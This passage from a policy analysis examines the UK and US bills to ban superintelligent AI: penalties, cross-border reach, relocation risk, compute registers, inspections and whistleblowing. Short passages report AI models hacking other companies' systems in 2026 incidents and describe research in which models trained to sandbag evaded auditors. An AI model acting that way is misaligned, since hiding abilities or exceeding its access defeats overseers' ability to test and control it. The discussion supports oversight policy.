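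A trial and appeal could take years, and the evidence might be the weights of an extremely dangerous model. The court would have to keep the weights on machines with no network connection, or keep test results and destroy the weights early. Destroying them early would be safer for the public, but the defendant might complain that she could no longer prove the model was harmless. Parliament could settle this in advance by requiring independent experts to test the model before the weights are destroyed and to preserve the results for both sides.

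Under the US bill, the new AI department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Tom's Guide reports that companies could also lose their authorisation to operate and any intellectual property and assets connected with a violation.

### The corporate death penalty

Sanders and Casar propose to punish organisations with what they call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. The penalties would also apply to anyone who tries to get round the ban or the pause, according to the sponsors' press release reproduced by Orlando Advocate.

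Dissolution solves the problem of the start-up that can afford its fine, because its investors lose the company. But a mistaken dissolution is difficult to reverse. A US jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, of obstructing justice in June 2002, after its staff had shredded documents about Enron, an energy company whose accounts it had audited. Andersen stopped auditing public companies within months, and nearly all of its roughly 85,000 staff worldwide had to find other jobs. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury the wrong test for criminal intent, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

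Prosecutors may also hesitate to charge a company if a conviction would destroy it. They would have more reason to hesitate if hospitals and banks used the company's AI models, and might offer it a settlement instead. A threat to have a court appoint a manager, who would stop the forbidden work and keep the lawful services running, would be more believable. Penalties can also target the people in charge. In Britain, the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 already lets the Crown Court ban someone from running companies for up to 15 years if they commit a serious offence connected with managing one, though they could still work as a researcher.

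### Nuclear and chemical weapons

Sanders and Casar describe their 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But the main US offence, under the Atomic Energy Act, carries 25 years to life in prison for anyone who knowingly helps develop, makes or possesses an atomic weapon without authority. The sponsors may have had another law in mind, which sets a maximum of 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power with a nuclear weapons programme.

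| Law or bill | Mental element of the main offence | Prison sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK draft | Intention or recklessness | Up to life |
| US bill | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years |
| US Atomic Energy Act | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| UK Chemical Weapons Act 1996 | Defendant can prove that she had no reason to suspect the object was a chemical weapon | Up to life |

The atomic weapons law sets severe penalties but requires knowledge, which people who build an atomic bomb almost always have. The US bill sensibly combines a lower mental element with a shorter sentence. The UK draft combines the lower mental element with a life sentence, so it relies heavily on judges to distinguish careless offenders from malicious ones. Parliament could instead reserve life sentences for people who intend to build a superintelligence and set a lower maximum, perhaps ten years, for recklessness.

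The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 is a better model for British drafters than the atomic weapons law, because chemicals, like AI models, have many legitimate uses. Section 2 makes it a crime to use, develop, produce, possess or transfer a chemical weapon. Whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends largely on its purpose, and the Act permits peaceful work and research into protection against chemical attacks. Proceedings in England and Wales need the Attorney General's consent. The security firm would be much safer under a law with a similar purpose test and consent requirement.

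Prosecutors have rarely used section 2. Ian Davison, a white supremacist from County Durham, received ten years in prison in 2010 for offences that included producing ricin, a poison made from castor beans. In 2015 Mohammed Ali, from Liverpool, received eight years for trying to buy ricin online from a seller who turned out to be an FBI agent. Both sentences were far below the maximum. British prosecutors have authorised charges under the Act against three Russians over the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, but none has stood trial because Russia does not extradite its citizens.

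There have been so few chemical weapons cases that it's hard to tell how much the threat of life imprisonment deters people. Hardly anyone wants a chemical weapon, and chemical companies have no commercial reason to make one. Licences and inspections also make the most dangerous substances hard to get. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to build more capable systems, so a ban on superintelligence would be a much harder test of criminal law.

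### Deterrence and silence

Research on ordinary crime suggests that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013), a review of the evidence, found little sign that lengthening already long sentences prevents much crime. Executives may weigh risks more carefully than ordinary criminals, but the chance of conviction matters to them too. Suppose a company that cares only about money expects to gain £1 billion from forbidden work and would be fined £3 billion if convicted. The fine deters it only if the chance of conviction is above one in three. If the company expects to gain £10 billion, the fine does not deter it even when conviction is certain.

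The threat of prison is probably the most useful part of both bills, because a company cannot serve a sentence for its executives. Some chief executives might risk a fine paid with shareholders' money if the chance of conviction were one in five, but far fewer would accept the same chance of 20 years in prison. There is little reason to think a life sentence would deter many more.

Penalties are little use once someone has built a superintelligence. Under the UK definition, a superintelligence can get round or defeat the police, so the state might be unable to arrest anyone, or might have more urgent problems. The law therefore has to deter people long before they finish, and officials need to hear about mistakes while there is still time to correct them.

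Severe penalties can discourage companies from reporting incidents. Much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 came from the companies involved. Anthropic found its break-ins by reviewing its own tests, and MeriTalk reports that Meta acknowledged a similar case, in which a model hacked another company after a mistake gave the model internet access. Even now, companies do not always report quickly. According to Global News, OpenAI told Australia about the June break-in on 10 September, in an email to a government department's generic address. If that email could have led to life sentences, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have spent longer on it and might have advised against sending it.

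Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others about mistakes that could have caused an accident. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The programme now receives around 100,000 reports a year, many about small errors that nobody else would have noticed.

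Competition law uses a harsher version of the same bargain. In 1993 the US Justice Department promised automatic immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it before an investigation began. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Severe penalties make such an offer more attractive because the informer avoids them. The offer works best when several companies share a secret and each fears that another will confess first. A secret AI project might involve only one company, in which case an employee would have to come forward.

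Clause 23 of the UK draft borrows from both approaches. Ministers would have to create a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from reporting accidents. A developer would benefit only if it showed that it had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. The scheme would also have to reduce the liability of anyone who substantially helps to expose another person's offence, provided they come forward before coming under investigation themselves.

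The most important question is whether a company that reports an accident will definitely avoid prosecution, and the draft leaves this to the regulations. A company facing a fine of billions is unlikely to report an accident if officials can still choose to prosecute it. The Chemical Weapons Act is clearer. The statute itself gives a defence to someone who discovers that she has a chemical weapon and takes all reasonable steps to tell the authorities as soon as she reasonably can. Parliament could give AI developers a similar defence if they stop the work, preserve the evidence and report within, say, three days. The defence should not cover intentional offences or companies that repeatedly report the same kind of accident.

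The timing also needs fixing, because the Act would come into force three months after royal assent but ministers would have six months to set up the self-reporting scheme. For up to three months, a developer who discovered an accident would have no scheme for reporting it and could face a life sentence for recklessness.

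## Deciding how far the ban reaches beyond the border

A developer who fears a life sentence in Britain could do the work in another country, so drafters have to decide which acts abroad, if any, should be crimes at home. If the ban stops at the border, companies can get round it by moving. If it goes much further, it will threaten to punish people for work that is legal where they do it, even though the police can't arrest them there.

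### When a state may punish acts abroad

A state usually justifies applying its criminal law in one of four ways.

- **Territory.** A state can punish anyone for a crime on its soil, and most states also claim crimes that only begin or end there.
- **Nationality.** It can punish its own citizens and companies for what they do anywhere. Britain does this for a few grave crimes, including murder and chemical weapons offences.
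- **Effects.** It can punish conduct abroad that causes harm at home. In the *Lotus* case (1927), an international court let Turkey try a French officer after his ship hit a Turkish one on the high seas and killed eight people. The United States has used a similar argument against foreign price-fixing cartels since the 1940s.
- **Protection.** It can punish foreigners abroad for threatening its security or basic functions, for example by spying or forging its currency, even before they do any harm.

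The protective basis seems to suit superintelligence well, particularly in the UK draft, which defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to national security. But a government that relies on this basis has to expect others to do the same. China could claim that an American laboratory threatens Chinese security and issue arrest warrants for its staff.

A state can also pass laws against conduct abroad much more easily than it can enforce them there. British police can't arrest someone in Texas, so Britain would have to ask for extradition. Under its 2003 treaty with the United States, the conduct must be punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. As long as American law allows the development of superintelligence, an American executive charged under the British Act would be safe from extradition at home, but she could be arrested if she travelled to Britain.

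Territory is the easiest basis to enforce, but it fits AI development badly. Staff in London might design a model, train it on rented chips in Texas and Norway, pay contractors in Kenya to rate its answers, and sell it to customers in Germany. The development then has no obvious single location. A company can also stop a training run, copy the partly trained weights to another country and resume training there.

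### Clause 38 of the UK draft

Sobel told PoliticsHome readers that his bill would prohibit development "on UK soil", and the reach of ControlAI's draft, set out in clause 38, depends almost entirely on where the activity takes place. An activity counts as taking place in the UK if "a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" happens there. A person whose only relevant activities take place wholly abroad commits no offence.

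Clause 38(2) extends this to people who direct, control, materially influence or cause activities in the UK. An executive in California who approved the budget for forbidden work in London would count as engaging in that work. An American investor might too, because the court may consider funding decisions, the allocation of staff and chips, and the power to end a project. Prosecutors would still have to prove intention or recklessness.

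The territorial limit in clause 38 applies to offences, not to the Home Secretary's powers. Clause 29 has no such limit, so she could apparently send an emergency direction to an American company about a model running in Virginia. But disobeying a direction is an offence, so clause 38 would apply, and the company could probably ignore the direction unless it also did enough of the work in Britain.

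English courts already use a similar test for crimes that cross borders, asking whether a "substantial measure" of the activity took place in England. In *R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010), two men published racially inflammatory material on a website hosted in California. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions because they had written, edited and uploaded the material in England.

The meaning of "substantial" is less settled than this suggests. In 1992, the House of Lords accepted that an area in and around South Yorkshire, with about 3 per cent of the UK's population, could be a "substantial part of the United Kingdom" under competition law. In *R v Golds* (2016), a murder case, the Supreme Court held that a "substantial" mental impairment must be important or weighty, not just more than trivial. A judge might prefer that stricter meaning when the defendant faces life in prison.

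It is also unclear which activity the UK part must be a substantial part of. A court could look at a whole training project, or it could treat one engineer's work on it as a separate activity. Clause 7 forbids work that facilitates the development of a superintelligence, even if the system is built outside Britain. If each person's work is a separate activity, the "substantial part" test would exclude very little, and almost any deliberate contribution from the UK could be a crime. A defendant would argue against that reading by pointing to clause 1, which says the Act's purpose is to prevent development "within the United Kingdom".

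### Four cases

**A London team directs a training run in Texas.** Suppose 200 people in London design the model, start the run remotely and decide each day whether to continue, while the chips and a maintenance crew are in Texas. This is probably an offence if the system meets the definition. All the computation happens abroad, but most of the technical and organisational steps happen in London, and *Sheppard and Whittle* supports looking at where people made the decisions. A judge is unlikely to count steps literally, which would give the opposite answer because the chips perform perhaps 10^26 operations while the staff make a few thousand decisions.

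The answer is less certain if the engineers are in Texas too and only the board is in London. Clause 38(2) doesn't clearly apply, because it covers people who direct activities that take place in the UK. Prosecutors would have to argue that a few board meetings were a substantial part of the organisational steps. Parliament could close this gap by making it an offence to direct forbidden work from the UK, wherever the work takes place.

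**An American firm does 5 per cent of a training run in a UK data centre.** That share could be enough on the South Yorkshire approach, but probably not on the approach in *Golds*. The court might also consider which part of the training the British chips did. Five per cent of the early training, which any other data centre could have done, seems less important than the final stage, in which the model learned to act on its own.

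Officials might find out about the firm's use of British chips even if it was not a crime. The test in clause 12 is the customer's share of the supplier's capacity, not the supplier's share of the run. If the supplier had 6,000 chips, this firm would be by far its largest customer. The supplier would also have to report any suspicion that someone was using its chips in connection with an offence. If the supplier knew what the run was for, it could be guilty itself, because all of its work took place in Britain.

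**A British citizen works for a laboratory abroad.** If she does all her work in San Francisco, she commits no offence, because liability under clause 38 doesn't depend on nationality. Clause 22, which makes people liable for contributing to someone else's crime, doesn't change this, since her employer commits no crime under the Act either. But she might spend a month at her parents' house in Bristol and write training code there. That work would be a tiny part of the project, but she would have done all of it in Britain. Whether she commits an offence then depends on whether the court treats the project or her own work as the activity, and the draft doesn't settle this.

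**UK customers use a model hosted abroad.** Clause 9 forbids deploying or operating a superintelligence, but the draft doesn't define "deploy" or "operate". A company that runs the model in Ireland could argue that it deploys and operates it there. Prosecutors could reply that the company causes its customers to operate the model in Britain by selling access there, which would bring it within clause 38(2). On that argument, customers who knew what the system was could also be committing an offence.

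Other laws deal with foreign services more directly. The EU's AI Act covers providers outside the EU that put systems on the EU market, and some systems whose output people use there. The Online Safety Act applies to foreign websites with a significant number of UK users. Parliament could use similar wording in a ban on superintelligence and state that ordinary users are not operators.

None of this would make it a crime to build a superintelligence in Nevada, even one that could defeat the British police. Pinsent Masons says the bill is meant to prevent development "within the UK and beyond", but outside the UK the bill relies on diplomacy and planning. Ministers would have to seek a treaty, prepare for a superintelligence built abroad, and report to Parliament each year on "cross-border enforcement and evasion risks".

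### The reach of the US bill

Sanders and Casar say in their summary that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. That wording sounds worldwide, but US courts presume that a statute covers only conduct in the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected a fraud claim by Australians who had bought shares in Australia, even though some of the alleged deception took place in Florida.

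The sponsors mostly treat foreign development as a matter for treaties, work with allies and export controls, according to the press release that Orlando Advocate reproduced. Prosecutors who wanted to apply the ban to acts abroad could cite *United States v. Bowman* (1922), in which the Supreme Court applied a law against defrauding the government to acts outside the country. They could argue that a ban on systems able to overthrow the government protects the government in the same way. It would be safer for Congress to state in the bill which acts abroad it covers.

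The bill's bans on possessing and funding forbidden systems, which Reason reported, could extend its reach abroad even without such a statement. If a New York fund sent money to a laboratory in Abu Dhabi, the forbidden act would arguably take place in New York. Under the UK draft, a London fund that did the same would probably not be breaking the law unless a court treated the payment as facilitating development. Possession is harder to locate. If a Seattle company controlled weights on a server in Iceland, an American court could find that it possessed them, but the company's lawyers would argue that the possession took place in Iceland.

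A foreign subsidiary is normally a separate legal person, so a US company might set one up, with its own staff and chips, to do the work. Congress dealt with this problem in its sanctions on Iran, which since 2012 have made American parent companies liable for certain dealings by foreign companies they own or control. Without a similar rule, prosecutors would have to show that the parent funded or directed the work from the United States. They could also use the bill's penalties for attempts to "circumvent" the ban, especially if the company had moved an existing project abroad.

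The bill could influence foreign developers most through the American market. The Los Angeles Times reports that, after the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. A company in Paris or Shenzhen would presumably need this approval to sell to American customers, wherever it had trained its model.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Few governments have banned a computing industry, so there is little direct evidence on how AI developers would react to a ban. The closest case is probably China's ban on bitcoin mining, which uses specialised computers to compete for new coins by solving numerical puzzles. In May 2021, a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown. Over the next few weeks, several provinces ordered mines to close, and power companies cut off their electricity. In September, central agencies banned new mines and ordered provinces to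 phase out the rest.

The Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, run by a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimated each country's share of the world's mining power.

| Country | April 2021, before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

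China's estimated share was zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 per cent in September. So much equipment could hardly have disappeared and returned in a month. The Cambridge researchers suggested that many miners had never stopped, and had used foreign internet connections to hide their location until they felt safer. The estimates of zero therefore probably exaggerate how well the ban worked at first.

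The August figures also exaggerate how many machines had moved. When China's 46 per cent disappeared from the total, every other country's share rose automatically. The American share would have gone from 17 to about 31 per cent, and Kazakhstan's from 8 to about 15, even if no machine had crossed a border.

The network's total computing power is better evidence of relocation. It roughly halved between May and July and was back near its old peak by the end of the year. Since the American share in January was more than twice its April level, American mining power must have at least doubled. Some of the equipment was new, but some came from China. BIT Mining, a Chinese company, delivered its first 320 machines to Kazakhstan in June 2021, but the country's grid ran short of power that winter and the authorities cut miners off.

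These estimates have serious limits. Cambridge used data from a few mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings) that together covered less than half of the network. It located miners by their internet addresses, which miners can disguise. The series ends in January 2022. China's share had also been falling since 2019, when it was about 75 per cent, so the ban may have accelerated a move already under way.

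China's ban on Bitcoin mining more than halved the country's share of mining, but after about seven months its effect on the world total was barely visible. The ban also made mining dirtier. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries et al., 2022) estimated that the renewable share of Bitcoin's electricity fell from about 42 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in August 2021, partly because miners lost access to Chinese hydropower. An AI ban could similarly push developers towards countries with weaker safety rules.

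### How AI developers might relocate

Training a frontier model and cryptocurrency mining both need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, people can run the machines from another country, and the product is digital. AI developers could move even more easily than miners in one respect, because they often rent their chips. A London company could rent computing power in Texas without shipping anything, and a multinational such as Google DeepMind could give a project to colleagues who already work in California.

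AI developers would find it much harder to hide than cryptocurrency miners do. A miner can run a few machines in a shed because each one works almost independently. Frontier training normally uses thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, which are hard to hide. A leading AI company also depends on well-known researchers, large investors and customers who want to know who they are dealing with, while miners sell a standard product to anonymous buyers. The covert mining that returned to China is therefore weak evidence that frontier laboratories would go underground after a ban.

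The evidence that companies would move abroad is stronger, at least for a ban in Britain. Most frontier development already takes place in the United States, so a British company could find chips, staff and investors there. If the United States passed a ban, its companies would have more trouble finding these elsewhere. Few other countries have enough suitable data centres, and building and powering more takes years. That delay might matter more than the number of companies that eventually moved.

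### What drafters could do about relocation

Parliament could apply the ban to British citizens and companies abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Act does. This can work quickly when people value their citizenship. In October 2022, the US government restricted Americans from helping China make advanced chips, and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a bill from US Senator Hawley, would similarly forbid "United States persons" to advance AI capabilities within China.

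If the ban covered British citizens working abroad, Britain would be threatening people it might never catch, and foreign laboratories could carry on with staff of other nationalities. Britain might also lose informants, because a British engineer in California who saw something alarming would hesitate to tell British officials if her own job was a crime. The case for covering British companies is stronger, because they could otherwise avoid the ban by moving the work to a foreign branch. They could still reincorporate elsewhere, but that would take some time and money. Parliament could also cover individuals who leave the UK to continue a project that the ban had stopped.

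Export controls on chips would work much better for the United States than for Britain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. The US government claims control over some foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology. Britain makes hardly any of these chips, so a British export ban would mainly stop companies from re-exporting imported chips.

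American export controls would also have to change their targets. The U.S. Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026) covers exports to "covered high-risk actors", but a developer escaping a ban might prefer to move to Canada or Japan. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for close allies. In May, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing it. Controls that included allies would reduce chipmakers' sales further and encourage other countries to develop their own chips.

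Controls on weights are useful against a company that wants to move a partly trained model abroad, because without the weights it would have to pay for the training again. But they are hard to enforce. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The researchers could also take their knowledge abroad and start again.

A government could instead ban companies from selling access to forbidden foreign systems within its borders. This would make relocating less profitable, but how much less depends on the size of the country's market. Britain accounts for roughly 3 per cent of the world economy and the United States for about a quarter, so a developer is much more likely to change its plans to keep American customers than British ones.

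A ban on sales of foreign AI to British customers would deprive them of a useful service, and some would get round the block. In 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to make ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian software developers' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading censorship rose. A sales ban would also leave the main danger in place, because a foreign superintelligence could attack British networks without having any British customers.

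## Finding out whether the ban is being broken

A government can't prosecute anyone for building a banned AI system until someone notices the work. AI development leaves several kinds of evidence, but most of it looks the same whether or not the project is legal.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Chipmakers, distributors, data centre operators | How much computing power a site has | What the chips are doing |
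| Electricity | Grid and network companies | A large site, often years before it opens | Whether the site trains models or serves customers |
| Cloud accounts | Cloud companies | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Who is behind a shell company, and whether the customer lied about the purpose |
| Staff | Employers, visa officials, recruiters | What a company is trying to do | Whether it has succeeded |
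| Model behaviour | Developers, users, government testers | What a system can do | Abilities that the tests miss or the system hides |

Officials learn most by comparing different sources of evidence. For example, they would have good reason to visit a company that says it runs customer service chatbots but has hired forty specialists in automated AI research. They can also learn from missing evidence. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Officials could infer less from silence by AI companies, which already keep many of their methods secret.

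### The chips and power a training run needs

The number of chips a training run needs is the total number of operations divided by the number one chip can perform during the run. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the US bill, therefore needs about 3,200 chips, which draw 4.5 megawatts (MW) at 1.4 kilowatts each. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, needs about 160,000 chips and 225 MW.

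The assumed speed is about 40 per cent of the maximum for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The power figure covers the chip and its share of the server, network and cooling. Assuming H100s and a 90-day run makes detection look easier, since newer chips do more work per watt and a developer could take longer than 90 days. The last column below assumes a newer chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second and draws 2 kilowatts.

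| Size of run | 90 days, older chips | One year, older chips | 90 days, newer chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 790 chips, 1.1 MW | 1,300 chips, 2.6 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 operations | 160,000 chips, 225 MW | 40,000 chips, 55 MW | 64,000 chips, 130 MW |

A register of sites above 10 MW would cover the larger run in every column. The developer could hardly hide such a site anyway, because it would need planning permission and a major grid connection. The smaller run would fit in a modest building or a corner of a large one.

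Britain may soon have a partial list of these sites. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, covers data centres of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW or more if they serve only their owner. A developer doing the smaller run would therefore probably be at a regulated site if it rented space, but possibly at an unregulated one if it used its own building. For a ban, Parliament would need to apply the 1 MW limit to both kinds of data centre.

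Officials can have a data centre on their list without knowing about every run inside it. The smaller run would use 2 per cent of a 225 MW data centre, so an official looking at the site's total power consumption would see nothing unusual. To find the run, she would need the operator's customer records.

### The register of computing capacity

Clause 12 of ControlAI's draft bill would provide those records. The Home Secretary could designate anyone who produces, supplies, distributes or controls AI chips in the UK, giving priority to the companies with the largest national share. Each designated company would keep a register of all its customers, how much computing capacity each one received and, as far as the company knew, what it was for. The Home Secretary could ask to see the whole register at any time, and would also receive regular returns from each company on its total capacity and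 largest customers.

The phrase "so far as is known to the provider" weakens the register considerably, because cloud companies would not have to ask what their customers are doing, and many promise not to look at customers' data. Parliament could require a signed statement of purpose from anyone renting more than, say, 500 chips. A customer could still lie, but the false statement would be useful evidence later.

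A bigger gap affects laboratories that own their chips. Such a laboratory could be designated because it controls computing capacity, and it would then have to report its total capacity. But the rest of the register covers the people a company supplies with capacity, and this laboratory may have no customers, so the draft doesn't clearly require it to report its own training runs. The developers with the most computing power could therefore have the least to report, unless regulations under another clause filled the gap. A duty to notify the Home Secretary before any run above a stated size would be simpler.

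All suppliers, designated or not, would have to report if they knew or suspected that someone was using their chips in connection with an offence. Banks have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that suspicion in that context means thinking there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the facts exist. Businesses now send the National Crime Agency more than 800,000 reports a year, many of them mainly to protect themselves. There are far fewer chip suppliers, so their reports would probably not overwhelm the Home Office, but vague guidance on warning signs would still lead them to report a lot of harmless customers.

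Money-laundering law also makes it a crime for a bank to warn a customer that it has reported them. The draft has no such rule, so a cloud company could warn a customer that the Home Office might investigate.

### Work that a chip register misses

Some dangerous work uses too few chips to be noticed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the US threshold. It then turned V3 into R1, which reasons through problems step by step and performed about as well as OpenAI's best released reasoning model on several tests. DeepSeek reported that this second stage used 512 chips and cost about $294,000. As training methods improve, more projects will fall below any fixed size threshold.

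The second stage is a particular problem because anyone can download an open-weight model that someone else has paid to develop, and train it further. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So a group that wanted to build a dangerous hacking system could start with a model only months behind the frontier, and British officials would have no record of the original training run if it had taken place abroad.

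Developers can also divide a run between sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained a model in 2024 on chips spread over three continents. Slow communication between distant sites limits this method. Judging by its size and training data, Prime Intellect's model took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the US threshold. The Home Office could still use a register to detect a divided run if it combined the returns from different suppliers and the customer used the same name with each. Customers could use different names, which is a reason to ask who owns each one, as banks must.

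Automated AI research is the hardest work to detect. A British company could have AI agents design experiments and write code while the model behind the agents ran on an American company's servers. Many of the small experiments could run on ordinary processors, which the draft's definition of compute excludes, so the British register would show almost nothing. The American company would have better evidence, because it could see thousands of requests about how to train models, but clause 12 covers only capacity made available in the UK.

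Even where officials can see the chips, training is getting harder to tell from normal use. In the older kind of training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange a lot of data, which produces a recognisable pattern in the network traffic. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, the model answers huge numbers of questions and a program scores the answers. Most of the chips in such a run are generating answers, as chips serving customers do.

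### Research on verification

Researchers have proposed ways to check what chips are doing without exposing a company's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six approaches that are largely independent, so someone who cheats and defeats one might still be caught by another. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

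One technical idea is "compute accounting". Officials add up the operations that a company's chips could have performed in a month, subtract the work the company has declared and ask about the difference. They can check a sample of the declared work by repeating it on trusted machines. This check is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different answers on two chips that add numbers in a different order, so a small mismatch might be innocent. Developers also repeat some operations for good reasons, which would let a cheat inflate the declared total. The paper proposes ways to deal with both problems, but many of the tools it describes do not exist yet or have had no serious testing against an opponent. It also covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so it offers little help with a 500-chip project.

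*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) looks at how to locate chips, check that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirm that a developer's test results are genuine. It uses training compute as a stand-in for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. It finds that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that inspectors with access to the data centre can often replace them.

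That finding is encouraging for a national ban. Both papers are mainly about rival states, which might never let each other's inspectors in. A government can give its officials a legal right to enter companies' sites in its own country, and could start with visits and paper records while engineers work on the chips.

Checking the location of chips remotely already has some commercial use. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. In one common design, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the question and reply together take no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but it would not show what the chip was computing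 or for whom.

### Precautions and inspections

The draft's other rules apply to the model and its developer. Before ministers can prescribe precautions under clause 13, they must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment". It must explain which threats the precautions address, how each precaution should reduce the risk, and why together they are adequate without being excessive. Ministers must review it at least every six months. The assessment would give inspectors a clear standard to check against. For example, a developer could show an inspector how it had filtered its training data, and the inspector could check a sample to see whether the filter worked.

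The draft doesn't expressly require developers to keep records of any of this, which may also limit the inspections. Clause 25 lets the Home Secretary order a challenge inspection, meaning a visit at short notice, if she reasonably suspects illegal development or automated AI research, or if the person has duties under the compute register or "monitoring obligations under section 13". But clause 13 contains precautions and no monitoring obligations. Unless the regulations created some, a developer with no reporting duties could refuse an inspection until the Home Secretary had grounds to suspect a serious crime. Suspicion that someone was operating a superintelligence, rather than developing one, isn't a ground for inspection either. Both omissions look accidental.

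Inspectors would not need a warrant or have to give notice, but they would have to come at a reasonable time and could not enter private homes. They could examine equipment, copy records and demand explanations. They could not force entry or take computers away, so if a company obstructed them, which would be a separate offence, the police would need a search warrant. The power to require access to "any AI system" is broader, and an inspector could apparently tell an employee in London to log in to a model on a server in Texas so that the inspector could test it.

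The draft allows inspectors to test a system without the developer watching or recording. The Home Secretary can then publish only general conclusions, so that the test questions stay secret. But a developer whose model failed might learn only that the model was too good at hacking, which would make the problem harder to fix and the result harder to dispute. A second team of government testers could check any failure before ministers acted on it.

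Confidential tests may still give the wrong answer if a model deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging"). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at AISI and elsewhere had one team train some models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Questioning the models was not enough because they convincingly imitated weaker ones. Further training on correct answers often brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes made a model that was not sandbagging appear to be.

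The draft lets inspectors "operate, test and interact with" a system, but a developer could argue that this does not include training it. Parliament should add that power. The inspectors would also need enough chips to do the training, preferably their own, since a developer can easily record what happens on its machines.

### Preserving the evidence

A developer can delete a model in minutes and leave no trace on the computer, whereas a chemical plant that has made nerve agent may still have traces of it on the walls. Clause 27 therefore lets the Home Secretary issue a preservation notice, which orders someone to keep specified data, systems or equipment unaltered. She need only reasonably consider that they may be relevant to her functions or to an investigation. The draft sets no limit on how long a notice can last.

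Preserving data would cost a company very little. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. A hundred copies of a trillion-weight model take up 200 terabytes, which would cost about $4,000 a month to store at a typical cloud price of $20 a terabyte per month. But a notice that froze thousands of chips would amount to a suspension, without the conditions that apply to suspension notices. The draft should limit notices about equipment to a few days, which is long enough to copy the data on it.

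A notice also works only if it arrives before the evidence disappears, and the Home Secretary would often send one when a company already knew it was in trouble. Parliament could require developers above a certain size to keep training logs and saved models for two years, whether or not they had received a notice. The saved models would attract thieves, so this rule would need strict security standards.

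### Insiders

An employee may be the only person who can tell an inspector what a project is for. Clause 24 gives ministers six months to set up a whistleblowing scheme with anonymous channels to a law enforcement body. Retaliation would be a crime. Britain's existing whistleblower law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, mainly lets workers claim compensation at an employment tribunal after their employer punishes them.

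The scheme would also give immunity to people who reported in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. Employees would need this protection because the draft makes them liable for their employer's crimes. However, the immunity in clause 24 covers only prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4. The main offences are in Parts 2 and 3, so the immunity may not cover them. Requiring reasonable steps is also hard on junior staff, who may have had no chance to prevent a breach.

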